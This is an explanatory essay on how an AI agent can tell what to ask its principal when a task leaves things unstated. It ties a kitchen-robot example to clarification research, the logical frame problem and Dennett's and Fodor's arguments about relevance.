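# The frame problem, relevance, and whether an agent can know what to ask

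## Why asking requires knowing what to ask about

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal someone has set for it. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for. Principals leave most of a task unsaid, partly because they expect the agent to know what anyone would know, and partly because they have not thought of everything themselves. An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can ask, either before it starts or while it works. Researchers disagree about how much an agent must already understand about people to choose its questions well.

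An owner tells a household robot to clear the kitchen counter before guests arrive. The counter has forty-three things on it. Three of them are a pill box, a vase of wilted flowers the owner kept from a funeral, and a jar of sourdough starter, a live culture of flour and water that bakers feed for months or years and that looks like spoiled dough. The other forty are things like cups, post, chargers and half an apple, and most of them can go in a cupboard or the bin. The owner may miss a dose that evening if the robot puts the pill box on a high shelf, and won't be able to replace the flowers if the robot throws them away.

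The owner mentioned none of this. An unstated feature is anything about a task, its setting or its effects that the request does not mention. That includes each object on the counter, along with its position, contents, owner and history. The 43 objects also form 903 pairs, and a few of those pairs need to stay together, like the pill box and the doctor's note under it. Nearly all of these features, such as which way the mug handles point, are not worth asking about.

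### The proposal and the objection

One line of thought in AI safety holds that an agent with a narrow task needs no broad knowledge of human values, because it can ask. Much of the material on this idea comes from Arbital, a wiki where Eliezer Yudkowsky and other researchers discussed how to make advanced AI do what people intend. Its page *Task-directed AGI* describes a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that carries out human orders of limited scope and leaves the long-run future to the people giving them. Describing how to do one task safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, might be simpler than describing everything people value. Such a system could also query its user before and during the work. Another Arbital page, *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, gives the example of an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The system should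 do only that, without using poisonous paint or running over people who stand in the way, and should check with the user before it acquires new resources or develops new technology.

Paul Christiano drew a related distinction in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious system would learn what its user wants over the very long term, well enough to carry on after the user dies. A narrow one learns that the user wants to schedule an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new problems, and it can keep asking the user questions as circumstances change.

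Neither version assumes that an agent will automatically know when or what to ask. In the Arbital proposal, the agent can query its user only "if an ambiguous situation arises and is successfully identified as ambiguous". Arbital also lists "Prioritizing what to query" among the issues still to work out.

The objection is that to ask about the jar, the robot must first single out the jar, and the possibility that somebody wants it, from everything else in the kitchen that the owner didn't mention. That seems to require a working knowledge of what people tend to mind, want and take for granted, whether the robot learned it or its designers built it in. This is roughly the knowledge the robot was supposed to be able to do without.

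Psychologists have made a similar point about people. At a seminar on computer techniques for beginners, Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, noticed that the beginners asked few questions while the more expert programmers asked so many that they dominated the discussion. Their explanation was that people need a structure of knowledge both to formulate a question and to interpret the reply. The beginners had many gaps in their knowledge but no framework in which to place them. Experts should also ask few questions about beginners' material, because they have few gaps to fill, so Miyake and Norman expected the most questions from people somewhere in between. The robot is trying to find out what its owner minds rather than to understand a subject, but its questions plausibly depend on prior knowledge too.

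According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the frame problem began in logic as the difficulty of stating what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers widened it into the problem of how a reasoner finds what is relevant to its task without examining everything it knows. A robot that must pick a few unstated features to ask about, out of thousands, faces this problem of relevance before it asks anything.

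One of two obvious workarounds is for the robot to ask about everything. At twenty seconds a question, one question per object takes more than fourteen minutes. The owner could have cleared the counter alone in that time, and the robot would still not have reached the doctor's note.

In a more careful version of the same idea, the agent changes only those features of its environment that the user has explicitly permitted it to change, and it limits its requests for permission. Zhang, Durfee and Singh formalized this in 2018 in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*. Their agent chooses queries to keep its worst-case regret low, where regret is the shortfall from the best it could have done. They model the problem as a factored Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step choice in which every state of the world is a list of features. The model therefore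 begins with the list. If "live culture" is not on the list, the agent cannot ask about it, whatever rule it uses to choose queries.

The agent can instead ask a single open question, such as "Is there anything here I should be careful with?" This takes little effort and is often a good idea, but it leaves the search to the principal, who is thinking about the guests and may remember the pills and forget the jar. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) gives a similar example, in which a learning agent on a barley farm asks an expert what else matters besides a high yield and high protein. The expert might truthfully mention bad publicity but leave out outbreaks of fungus, which also matter.

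*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent plans tasks such as vehicle routing for an operator who knows facts that appear in neither the request nor the records. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, because an open question such as "any other constraints?" would reveal every hidden fact. This rule suits a test of whether an agent can work out for itself what information it is missing. In practice, the person an agent works for would usually answer an open question, but seldom completely.

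### Four steps to a question

Between the jar on the counter and the question "Do you want to keep this?" lie four steps, which can fail separately.

The robot can ask about a feature only if it can represent it. If it sorts the contents of jars only into "food" and "spoiled food", it cannot assign even a small probability to the possibility that the jar holds a live culture that someone feeds. This is true even if its camera records every bubble in the dough.

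It also has to recognize that someone might care. A robot could represent the flowers in full, including their species, their age and the name on the card, without knowing that people keep dead flowers after a funeral. *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) discusses a case similar to the kitchen scene, in which a robot tidies a desk with an elaborate Lego sports car on it. A language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text of its own, reasons about how to tidy each object before it asks a question. An ordinary toy car can be tidied away, but one that somebody has assembled should stay where people can see it, so the model asks whether this one is made of Lego. That question depends on the belief that people take pride in what they build. The robot looks for the answer with its camera instead of asking a person, but it needs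 that belief to know where to look. Kwon and colleagues add that good commonsense expectations reduce how much people have to specify.

The agent must then judge whether the question is worth asking. The owner's patience is limited, and a wrong guess about a mug does little harm. The agent can use decision theory to calculate whether the jar merits an interruption, once somebody has supplied the probabilities and the stakes. How important a fact sounds is a poor guide to whether it is worth asking about. In one of the tasks that Tang and colleagues built, two vehicles carry passengers door to door. The hidden fact that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 changes the best plan. A fact of the same form about vehicle 2 sounds just as pressing, but the same plan is optimal whether or not it holds, so asking about it would not improve the plan.

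Finally, the robot must word the question so that the owner can answer it. "Should I keep the jar of bubbling dough by the window?" will probably get a useful answer, while "How should I treat organic matter?" will not. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) also separates determining when clarification is needed from wording the question, and links the difficulty of both to language models being trained mainly to answer questions.

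The objection is mainly about whether an agent can represent a feature and recognize that someone might care about it. The agent must do both before it can decide whether a question about that feature is worth asking and how to word it. It can do these later steps badly, but doing them better will not lead it to ask about the jar if that question is not among those it is considering. The steps overlap somewhat, because deciding whether to ask about the jar requires the robot to estimate how much the owner would mind losing it, and that estimate depends on the same understanding of what people care about.

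### Ambiguity and omission

A request is ambiguous when it has several readings. "Clear the counter" can mean to empty it or to make it presentable, and a robot that knows the language can get both readings from the words. But when a request leaves something out, such as the sourdough, nothing in the wording points to the gap, so the robot can't find it by rereading the sentence.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for three parts of a task, each of which can be ambiguous or missing: the goal, the context the agent needs for the work, and the constraints on what it may do. The scheme applies to the kitchen roughly as follows.

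| Part of the task | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Clear the counter" (empty it, or tidy it?) | "Guests are coming at six", with no instruction |
| Context | "Use the box in the hall", where there are two | "Put the dishes away", with no word on where they go |
| Constraint | "Don't throw out anything important" | No mention that the jar must stay |

The bottom row shows the most important difference here. "Don't throw out anything important" is vague, but the robot can infer from it that something on the counter is important and start looking. It can infer nothing from the owner's silence about the jar, because the owner didn't mention the apple either. An implicit constraint is a condition that the principal expects the agent to respect but has not stated. Huang and colleagues deliberately build pairs of tasks that contrast ambiguous constraints with implicit ones. In one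 scheduling task, the ambiguous version prohibits the use of clearly secret material but describes the tools for reading profiles as resources for the job, so the agent has a rule and must consider how far it applies. The other version omits the prohibition from the request, but the evaluation still requires the agent to follow it.

Some omissions become obvious when the agent attempts the task. *LHAW* (2026) uses "underspecification" only for requests that lack critical information and that nobody can carry out without it, and notes that users may not know which details are necessary. (More commonly, a task is called underspecified if its description leaves out or blurs something the agent needs in order to do it as the principal wants.) A robot that does not know where the dishes go will notice as soon as it is holding a plate. Similarly, in the example in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification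 in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, an attempt to use a piece of software fails for lack of information, and the failure prompts the question. But the robot can throw away the jar, wipe the counter and report success without seeing any sign of a mistake until the owner next wants to bake.

Every omission is logically an ambiguity, since "clear the counter" could mean "clear it, jar included" or "clear it except for the jar", but the robot can write down the second reading only after it has thought of the jar as a possible exception. Arbital has an example in which the rival readings are easier to find. A system sees photographs of camouflaged tanks, all taken on sunny days, and of empty forests, all taken on cloudy days. It should notice that "tanks" and "sunny days" both fit, and check with the user which was intended. The alternatives are in the photographs, and the system can find them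 if it looks for more than one pattern. For an omission, the alternatives have to come from somewhere other than the request, and the obvious source is knowledge of what people keep on kitchen counters and why.

### Where the knowledge can sit

Much current work concerns agents in which a language model chooses the actions. The harness is the software that gives the model tools and context and runs its loop of actions. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one for robots. On each turn, the harness assembles what the model will read, including the instruction, fresh camera images, a list of known objects with their positions, and notes from earlier tasks. The model then names one tool, such as one for grasping. The harness runs that tool and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats until the model names no tool.

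In this design, asking is one of the model's tools. It sends a question to a person and waits for the reply, for instance to choose between lookalike objects or to get permission "before touching something personal". The model decides when to use it, under a standing instruction to ask if the request and the evidence are "genuinely insufficient". In one demonstration, the user wants a bottle of water, the robot finds no plain water, and it asks which of the other drinks to bring. The robot could notice that gap because the request specified water. To ask before touching something personal, though, the model must first recognise the thing as personal.

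People can do part of this recognising in advance and put the results in the harness. Wang and colleagues include a page of rules on what to remove and what to keep when tidying a desk, which the model can load when a task seems to match. The room-tidying tasks in *RobotAgentBench* (2026) come with a "household memory" that specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste. The robot needs little grasp of human concerns for anything such notes cover, because the person who wrote them has already applied that understanding. If the kitchen notes mention the pill box and the flowers but not the jar, the robot must rely on what its model has learned about jars of grey, bubbling dough and the people who keep them.

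## The frame problem in logic

People write the notes in a robot's harness in ordinary language, but in the 1960s some researchers hoped to use mathematical logic to write down what a machine needs to know. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) describes a program that would decide what to do by proving that a plan achieves its goal. The paper also lists questions that an intelligent machine should be able to answer from its model of the world, including "What does he want?" and whether it can figure out how to do something or has to get information from someone else.

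### Blue paint and the garden

McCarthy and Hayes used a formal language called the situation calculus, in which a situation is the complete state of the universe at one instant. Nobody can describe a situation completely, so a program holds only some facts about it. A fluent is a property that can differ from one situation to another, such as whether it is raining in a certain place. Later authors write do(a, s) for the situation that results from doing action a in situation s.

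An effect axiom is a formula for what an action changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two, for painting and moving things, which look like this in the later notation:

1. Colour(x, c, do(Paint(x, c), s)): after someone paints x in colour c, x has colour c.
2. Position(x, p, do(Move(x, p), s)): after someone moves x to place p, x is at p.

In the initial situation, S0, object A is red and in the house. A robot paints it blue, which leads to situation S1, and then moves it to the garden, which leads to S2. Anyone would expect a blue object in the garden, but the logic delivers less than that:

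- Axiom 1 gives Colour(A, Blue, S1), so A is blue after the painting.
- Neither axiom gives A's position in S1. The robot knows that A was in the house in S0, but S1 is a different situation.
- Axiom 2 gives Position(A, Garden, S2).
- Neither axiom gives A's colour in S2, because axiom 1 applies only when the last action was painting.

A conclusion follows in logic only if it is true in every model of the premises, meaning every imaginable world that fits them. A world in which objects turn green whenever someone moves them fits both axioms and everything known about S0. The obvious remedy is to rule such worlds out with frame axioms, which state what an action leaves alone (the arrow means "if … then"):

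3. Colour(x, c, s) → Colour(x, c, do(Move(x, p), s)): moving a thing does not change its colour.
4. Position(x, p, s) → Position(x, p, do(Paint(x, c), s)): painting a thing does not change its position.

Axiom 3 lets us infer that the object is still blue in S2 because it was blue in S1, which completes the proof. McCarthy and Hayes had the same problem when they tried to prove that someone who looks up a phone number and dials it will get into conversation. They could not prove that the caller still had a telephone after looking up the number, so they had to assume it.

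One such assumption does no harm, but most actions leave most properties unchanged, so M actions and N properties need almost M × N frame axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is 99,500 axioms if each action changes five properties. Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number at about twice M × N, since a property that is false also needs an axiom to keep it false. Their examples of actions that don't change an object's colour include using the phone and electing a new prime minister of Canada. Somebody has to think of all these axioms, and the program then has to reason with them.

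### Letting things stay as they are

People seem to manage with one rule of thumb, the law of inertia, under which a property stays the same unless something is known to change it. The rule has an open-ended set of exceptions, so a conclusion drawn from it may have to be withdrawn when more is learned. Classical logic cannot express this because it is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. For example, a robot that moves the blue object A to the garden should conclude that A is still blue, but should withdraw that conclusion if it learns that it put A in a pot of red paint. In classical logic, it would conclude that A is red and still hold that A is blue, which is a contradiction.

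Researchers therefore built nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can cancel a conclusion. McCarthy's version, circumscription, marks exceptions with a special predicate, Ab, for "abnormal". Under a general axiom, every property persists through every event unless the combination of the two is abnormal. The logic then uses only minimal models, in which no abnormality could be removed without breaking an axiom. McCarthy hoped this would yield the law of inertia.

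It did not, as Hanks and McDermott (1986) showed in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* with an example now known as the Yale shooting problem. It has four axioms. A person is alive at the start. Loading a gun makes it loaded. Shooting the person with a loaded gun makes them dead, and is abnormal with respect to their staying alive. Everything that is not abnormal persists. Somebody loads the gun, waits, and shoots. No axiom mentions any effect of waiting, so the gun should still be loaded and the person should die. But the axioms have two minimal models:

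| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | being alive does not survive the shot | being loaded does not survive the wait |

Working forwards in time gives the intended model. Nothing forces an abnormality during the loading or the wait, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills the person. Working backwards gives the unintended model. If one assumes that the shot is normal and the person survives it, the gun cannot have been loaded in S2. It was loaded in S1, so something abnormal must have happened during the wait.

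Every model has at least one abnormality, because if the gun stays loaded, the shot produces one, and if it doesn't, that is itself an abnormality. Each model in the table has exactly one, and neither abnormality includes the other, so circumscription does not favor the intended model. It supports only conclusions that hold in both models, so it does not settle whether the person is alive or dead.

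Yoav Shoham proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which gives the right answer here. Hanks and McDermott agreed that it does, but noted that if several years had passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume the gun was no longer loaded. They also complained that the real theory of reasoning now lay in choosing which models to prefer. People based that choice on the answer they already knew was right, and used the logic only to record it.

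### Reiter's successor state axioms

Other researchers went back to classical logic and listed, for each property, everything that can change it, rather than listing what each action leaves unchanged. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* gives an example from Andrew Haas: if a robot was holding an object and no longer is, it must have put the object down. This one axiom implies that the robot is still holding the object after any other action.

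Raymond Reiter made this into a general recipe in 1991. Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, set it out as follows. For a property F and any action a that is possible in situation s, the successor state axiom has the form

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here ↔ means "if and only if", ∨ "or", ∧ "and", and ¬ "not". The formula γ⁺ covers all the ways an action can make F true, and γ⁻ all the ways an action can make it false. In words, F holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For colour, the axiom could be

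Colour(x, c, do(a, s)) ↔ a = Paint(x, c) ∨ (Colour(x, c, s) ∧ ¬∃d a = Paint(x, d))

where ∃d means "there is some colour d such that". So a thing is blue after an action if someone has just painted it blue, or if it was blue before and nobody has just painted it. Object A is blue in S1 because the action was Paint(A, Blue). The next action was Move(A, Garden), which is not a painting, so A is still blue in S2. No frame axiom is needed, and an election in Canada leaves A blue too, because the axiom applies to every action at once.

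The count falls to about one axiom per property, so the example with 100 actions needs about 1,000 axioms instead of nearly 100,000. To add an action, the designer only has to amend the axioms for the few properties it affects, instead of writing almost 1,000 new frame axioms.

The saving depends on a completeness assumption, that γ⁺ and γ⁻ cover every possible cause of a change in F. The axiom rules out all other causes, so if the designer forgot the pot of paint, the robot will conclude that A comes out of it still blue. Reiter's logic is monotonic, so adding an axiom about the pot would produce a contradiction instead of withdrawing that conclusion. The designer has to rewrite the axiom for colour, which a nonmonotonic logic was supposed to make unnecessary.

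*A Hierarchical Situation Calculus* points out that the axiom for a property can still become very complicated if many actions influence it, though this is probably unavoidable in any approach. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from an inferential one. Even with a short description, a program may have to infer separately for each of its 1,000 properties that the last action did not affect it.

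### Spoons and potatoes

The ramification problem is how to handle an action's indirect effects without listing them all. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a teacup with a spoon in it out of a cupboard, so the spoon moves too. But if the axiom for position has the same form as the one for colour, it entails that the spoon is still in the cupboard, because nobody performed the action of moving the spoon.

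Adding a rule that anything in a cup is where the cup is does not solve the problem, because the rule and the axiom for position together put the spoon in two places. Bacchus and colleagues explain that such rules can contain hidden effect axioms, which make the designer's list of causes incomplete. One solution in Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024), *Reasoning about Action and Change*, is to separate basic properties, which actions change directly, from derived properties, which the program then works out from general laws. Being in the cup would be a basic property of the spoon and would persist when the robot moves the cup. The spoon's location in the kitchen would be derived from the cup's.

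Nonmonotonic logic proved useful for the frame problem after all. In 1980, Reiter proposed a default rule under which a property persists whenever it is consistent to assume that it does. Lifschitz writes in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* that Hanks and McDermott tested a different default, about abnormality, so their example never refuted Reiter's. By 2001, programmers had used Reiter's rule in software that checked whether the Space Shuttle's crew could still manoeuvre when several parts of the steering system had failed. Flipping a switch in that system had many indirect effects, and Reiter's default handled them more easily than lists of causes would have.

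The qualification problem is that an action has endless preconditions. In a standard example, turning the key starts a car only if there is fuel, the battery is charged, and nobody has stuffed a potato into the exhaust pipe. McCarthy and Hayes gave seven reasons why looking up and dialling a phone number might not lead to a conversation. For example, the page may be missing, the caller may be blind, or someone may have deliberately inked out the number. They remarked that one can think of as many more reasons as one likes. They tentatively suggested stating what normally happens and letting the program rely on that unless it has information to the contrary.

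Such a default also means that people are asked fewer questions. A robot that assumes the exhaust pipe is empty will not ask every morning whether there is a potato in it. But the default has to be right about what is normal. If the designer's rule is that grey, bubbling dough is normally spoiled, the kitchen robot has no reason to ask about the sourdough starter before throwing it out.

### What the designer supplies

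The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved", and logicians can now choose among several workable solutions. That seems right, provided one remembers what the problem was. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues define it as a problem about encoding actions, which does not concern the choice of fluents used to model the system. Bacchus and colleagues likewise begin by supposing that somebody has already written down all the causal laws. A person chooses the properties and the causes, and the logic then works out what stays the same. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that even the law of inertia depends on this choice, since whether most things stay the same depends on what one counts as a property.)

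An agent built this way, like the permission-seeking one that Zhang, Durfee and Singh modelled, can ask only about properties on its list. Some of the formal languages that Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues survey include testing actions, which change what the agent knows without changing the world. After testing f, the agent knows whether f is true. Asking the owner about f and getting an honest answer is much like such a test, but f has to be a property the language already contains.

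Listing a property isn't enough either. Suppose the designer includes Alive(x) but forgets that throwing a culture in the bin will kill it. The successor state axiom then entails that the culture is still alive in the bin. Because the axioms allow only one outcome, the robot has no doubt that a question could settle.

Reiter's work makes long lists of properties more practical. With 100 actions, going from 1,000 properties to 10,000 adds about 9,000 axioms instead of nearly 900,000. A patient designer could therefore include live cultures, funeral flowers and many other things, but would still have to think of them, just as people do when they write household notes for a harness.

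An agent with a complete and correct list would know what an action changes, but not which changes anyone minds. Suppose the robot has 1,000 properties and its plan for clearing the counter would alter sixty of them. The logic lets the robot ignore the other 940 without asking the owner about them. The remaining sixty include the position of the jar, the weight of the bin, the direction of the mug handles and the amount of light reaching the counter. The owner's request for a clear counter settles a few of these, but nothing in the axioms distinguishes the loss of the starter from the extra weight in the bin.

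A designer could add a property such as Minds(owner, change). The robot could then ask whether the owner minds each of the sixty changes, which would take twenty minutes at twenty seconds a question. To ask about only two or three, it would need further axioms about when owners are likely to mind, and those would have to cover medicine, bereavement and baking. Impact measures, which are proposals to penalise an agent for its side effects, also require someone to decide which changes count and how much.

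## Dennett and Fodor on why relevance is hard to compute

Successor state axioms do not address the philosophers' wider frame problem, which is the problem of relevance. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called this problem "the whole pudding", a name he borrowed from Patrick Hayes, and introduced it with a story about three robots.

### Three robots and a bomb

The first robot, R1, only has to look after itself. It learns that its spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. It finds the room and the key, sees that the battery is on a wagon, and works out that an action called PULLOUT(Wagon, Room, t) will bring the battery out. The action works, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but had never concluded that the bomb would come out with the battery.

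The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before it acts. In the same room, it also considers pulling out the wagon and starts deducing the consequences. It proves that the walls will stay the same colour, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels when the bomb goes off.

Next the designers teach a third robot, R2D1, to label each implication as relevant or irrelevant and to ignore the irrelevant ones. They find it sitting outside the room and yell at it to do something. It replies that it is "busily ignoring some thousands of implications". It is still adding irrelevant implications to the list of those it must ignore when the bomb goes off again.

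R1 fails because it doesn't use a fact in its memory at the right moment. R1D1 fails because it keeps deriving true conclusions, which never run out and are nearly all useless. R2D1 fails even though nothing in the story suggests that it labels any implication wrongly. It has to derive and examine each implication before labelling it, which is the work the labels were supposed to save. Dennett quotes Marvin Minsky on why classical logic can't solve this problem. Because the logic is monotonic, a system with added axioms about relevance still produces all the unwanted theorems, "plus annoying statements about their irrelevancy". Dennett concludes that a robot needs to be a system that "genuinely ignores most of what it knows" and chooses what to use without considering everything first.

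The same thing can happen with questions. Suppose the kitchen robot reviews every question it could put to its owner, estimates whether each is worth the interruption, and asks only the best one. This spares the owner the bad questions, but the robot still has to compose each one in order to reject it. One question for each object and each pair makes 946, which a computer could review in moments. But the owner may also care about larger groups, such as five cups that belong to a set, and 43 objects form nearly nine trillion groups. At a million questions a second, the review would take about a hundred days, so the robot would still be working through it when the guests arrived.

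Better probabilities would not help much. Dennett imagines giving R1D1 perfect ones. It assigns probability 0.7864 to the wagon's wheels making an audible noise, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon. It still has to find the belief about the bomb among all the others. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, which concerns what to expect on the basis of experience. The kitchen robot could have an excellent estimate of the chance that the jar holds a live culture and never look it up.

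Dennett also quotes a story of McCarthy's about a man who notices too much of what a puzzle leaves unstated. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. The man proposes using a bridge half a mile upstream. When told that the puzzle mentions no bridge, he answers that it doesn't rule one out. Later he suggests a helicopter and a winged horse, and objects to the official solution because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. The wording doesn't exclude any of these possibilities or mark them as silly. Anyone who sets a puzzle relies on the solver to know which unstated possibilities to ignore.

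### Fodor's argument

Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty extended beyond robots to the theory that thinking is a kind of computation. He started by contrasting perception with thinking. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to someone who knows they are equal. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, calls such a perceptual process encapsulated, meaning that it can't use most of what the person knows. Choosing a chess move, however, can depend on anything the player believes about the position, the opponent, or whether it would be kinder to lose. Fodor compares this sort of thinking to scientific discovery.

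He developed the argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), in an essay of 1987, and in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. When people settle what to believe, information on any subject may turn out to bear on the matter.
2. Whether a piece of information bears on it, and how strongly, depends on the rest of what the person believes.
3. Computation, as the classical theory of mind understands it, responds only to local properties of symbols, such as which symbols a sentence contains and in what order.
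4. So a computation can take account of the whole body of belief only by going through all of it.
5. For everyday purposes, that is far too much to go through.
6. People nevertheless settle everyday questions quickly and fairly well.
7. Therefore they don't do it by computation of this kind.

In the kitchen example, the closing of a bakery three streets away seems to have nothing to do with a jar, but it does if the kitchen's owner took up baking when the bakery closed. The classical theory, as Ludwig and Schneider (2008) define it, admits only properties that a mental representation has regardless of its relations to others. The sentence "The bakery has closed" consists of the same words whatever else the robot believes, so the robot can't tell from the sentence alone that it bears on the jar. On premise 5, *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005)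 quotes Fodor's example of someone who sees clouds and wonders about taking an umbrella. Fodor writes that the sum of that person's beliefs is "vastly too large a space to have to search".

*Yes, It Does*, Susan Schneider's reply to the 2000 book, separates the worry about relevance from a worry about global properties, which a thought has only through its place in a larger plan. For example, the thought "The guests are coming by train" may simplify one plan and complicate another. The distinction is useful because a fast, well-indexed memory might make premise 5 false without explaining what makes anything in that memory relevant.

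Fodor called the practical result "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". If any further fact might matter, the reasoning itself doesn't show when to stop. Once the robot has thought of the pills and the flowers, it has no sign that it should ask about one more object. If it looked for another hour and found nothing, it would still have no sign that it had finished.

Premise 5 looks weaker than Fodor made it sound. Shanahan and Baars point out that a large search need not be a hard one. In computer science, whether a problem is intractable depends on how steeply the time needed to solve it grows with its size. With a well-ordered index, search time grows very slowly, and finding one entry among a billion takes about thirty steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants this but doubts that it addresses Fodor's real concern. A search engine can find every page that mentions both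 "banana" and "mandolin", but somebody has to type in the words, and it is still a mystery how a reasoner could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant. Likewise, the kitchen robot can instantly retrieve everything it knows about sourdough, but only after it has thought to look up sourdough.

Steven Pinker, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, attacks the comparison with science instead. He thinks Fodor has credited everyday common sense with what the scientific community achieved over millennia, so the gap between human thinking and computational models may be an illusion. That seems right about the more ambitious readings of premise 2, on which everything a person believes must be taken into account. Seeing that a jar of dough might be worth keeping doesn't require anything like a scientific revolution. But an ordinary visitor can see it at a glance, drawing on what they know of baking,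 biology and other people's kitchens, and that speed still needs explaining.

### Letting sleeping dogs lie

Most programs avoid R1D1's failure with what Drew McDermott called in 1987 the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates the parts of its record that an action directly changes and leaves the rest as they were. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's teacup example, the robot would revise its beliefs about the cup and the cupboard without considering any spoon. The amount of computation then depends on how much the action changes, not on how many facts the robot has stored.

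Dennett criticizes an earlier version of the idea, in which an action changes only what its definition explicitly lists. R1 reasoned in much the same way about the bomb. A robot that carried a plate of turkey to the table would believe that it had left the turkey in the kitchen. The designer can correct the definition of "plate", but other unexpected errors will appear. The Encyclopedia asks how the robot could ever determine that it had revised every belief that needed revising.

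A robot choosing questions could likewise consider only what its plan directly changes. This is sensible because it rules out the ceiling, the neighbours and yesterday's weather but keeps the jar, which is about to move. However, the doctor's note under the pill box may get lost in the same way as the spoon.

### Fridgeons, grue and "whatever changes"

The strategy works because of the law of inertia. Most things stay as they were, so the facts the program leaves alone are usually still true. In his 1987 essay, Fodor questions what "most things" means. He defines a particle as a "fridgeon" at a given time if and only if his fridge is switched on at that time. Switching the fridge on turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon, which changes an astronomical number of properties.

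Logicians can describe this change in one short formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so the technical solutions still work. But fridgeons cast doubt on the justification for relying on inertia. Most things stay the same if we count only colours and positions, but not if we also count fridgeons. Leaving fridgeons out requires a reason to prefer some properties to others, and that reason can't be that most things stay the same.

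Nelson Goodman had earlier made a similar point about induction. Thorn and Schurz (2024) define an object as "grue" if and only if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue. If we expect unexamined emeralds to be like the examined ones, we should expect them to be green and also to be grue, which for an unexamined emerald means blue. So induction, like the law of inertia, needs the right predicates.

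The rule "ask about whatever your plan would change" also depends on which properties the robot uses to describe the world. Call an object "jarside" if it shares a counter with a jar of dough. If the robot bins the jar first, the other 42 objects on the counter all stop being jarside, and the rule produces 42 extra questions. If the robot's records cover only the total weight of food in the house, moving the jar from the counter to the kitchen bin changes nothing in them, and the rule produces no questions. The rule gives a short and sensible list only if somebody has already picked properties that people have views about. The earlier figure of sixty changes out of a thousand properties depended on such a choice.

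Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, have a good answer to why nobody thinks about fridgeons. They argue that relevance favours concepts from which a lot follows. Once you have inferred that a particle is a fridgeon, nothing further follows. But if you learn that some food is refrigerated, you can infer that it will keep longer and taste different, and these facts have further consequences.

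This also rules out "jarside", but it doesn't solve the robot's problem. Ordinary physics lets the robot infer a great deal from the humidity of the kitchen or the weight of the bin, but the owner cares about neither. The robot can infer almost nothing about the physical world from the fact that the flowers came from a funeral. That fact mostly bears on how the owner would feel on finding them gone, which the robot can infer only if it already knows something about grief.

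### Effect against effort

Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory is a general account of what people attend to, and fridgeons are a side issue in it. On their account, information is more relevant the greater its cognitive effect, meaning the beliefs it allows someone to form or revise, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Suppose you have a ticket in a lottery with prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant than "You have won $10, $500, or $1000", because you learn more from it for no extra effort. It is also more relevant than a riddle about square roots from which you could work out that you had won $500, because you would learn the same thing from the riddle with more effort.

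Sperber and Wilson accept that no mind could compare all the combinations of new information and memory to find the most relevant one, since the effort would defeat the purpose. A mind can begin with whatever is easiest to notice and whatever comes most readily to mind. It can then put more effort into a line of thought that is yielding more and, after a short grace period, drop one that yields less and less. This also answers Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking, because people always have several trains of thought competing for attention, and one stops when another seems likely to yield more.

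They say openly that this does not solve the frame problem as Fodor defines it, and they think nobody solves it. Fodor asks how people manage to take all the relevant evidence into account, and their short answer is that "we don't." In their example, you choose osso bucco as Granny's main course because she likes Italian food and complains that you always serve her kedgeree. You have far more evidence about her tastes than that, including a remark that one can't find good veal any more, but you use only a little of it.

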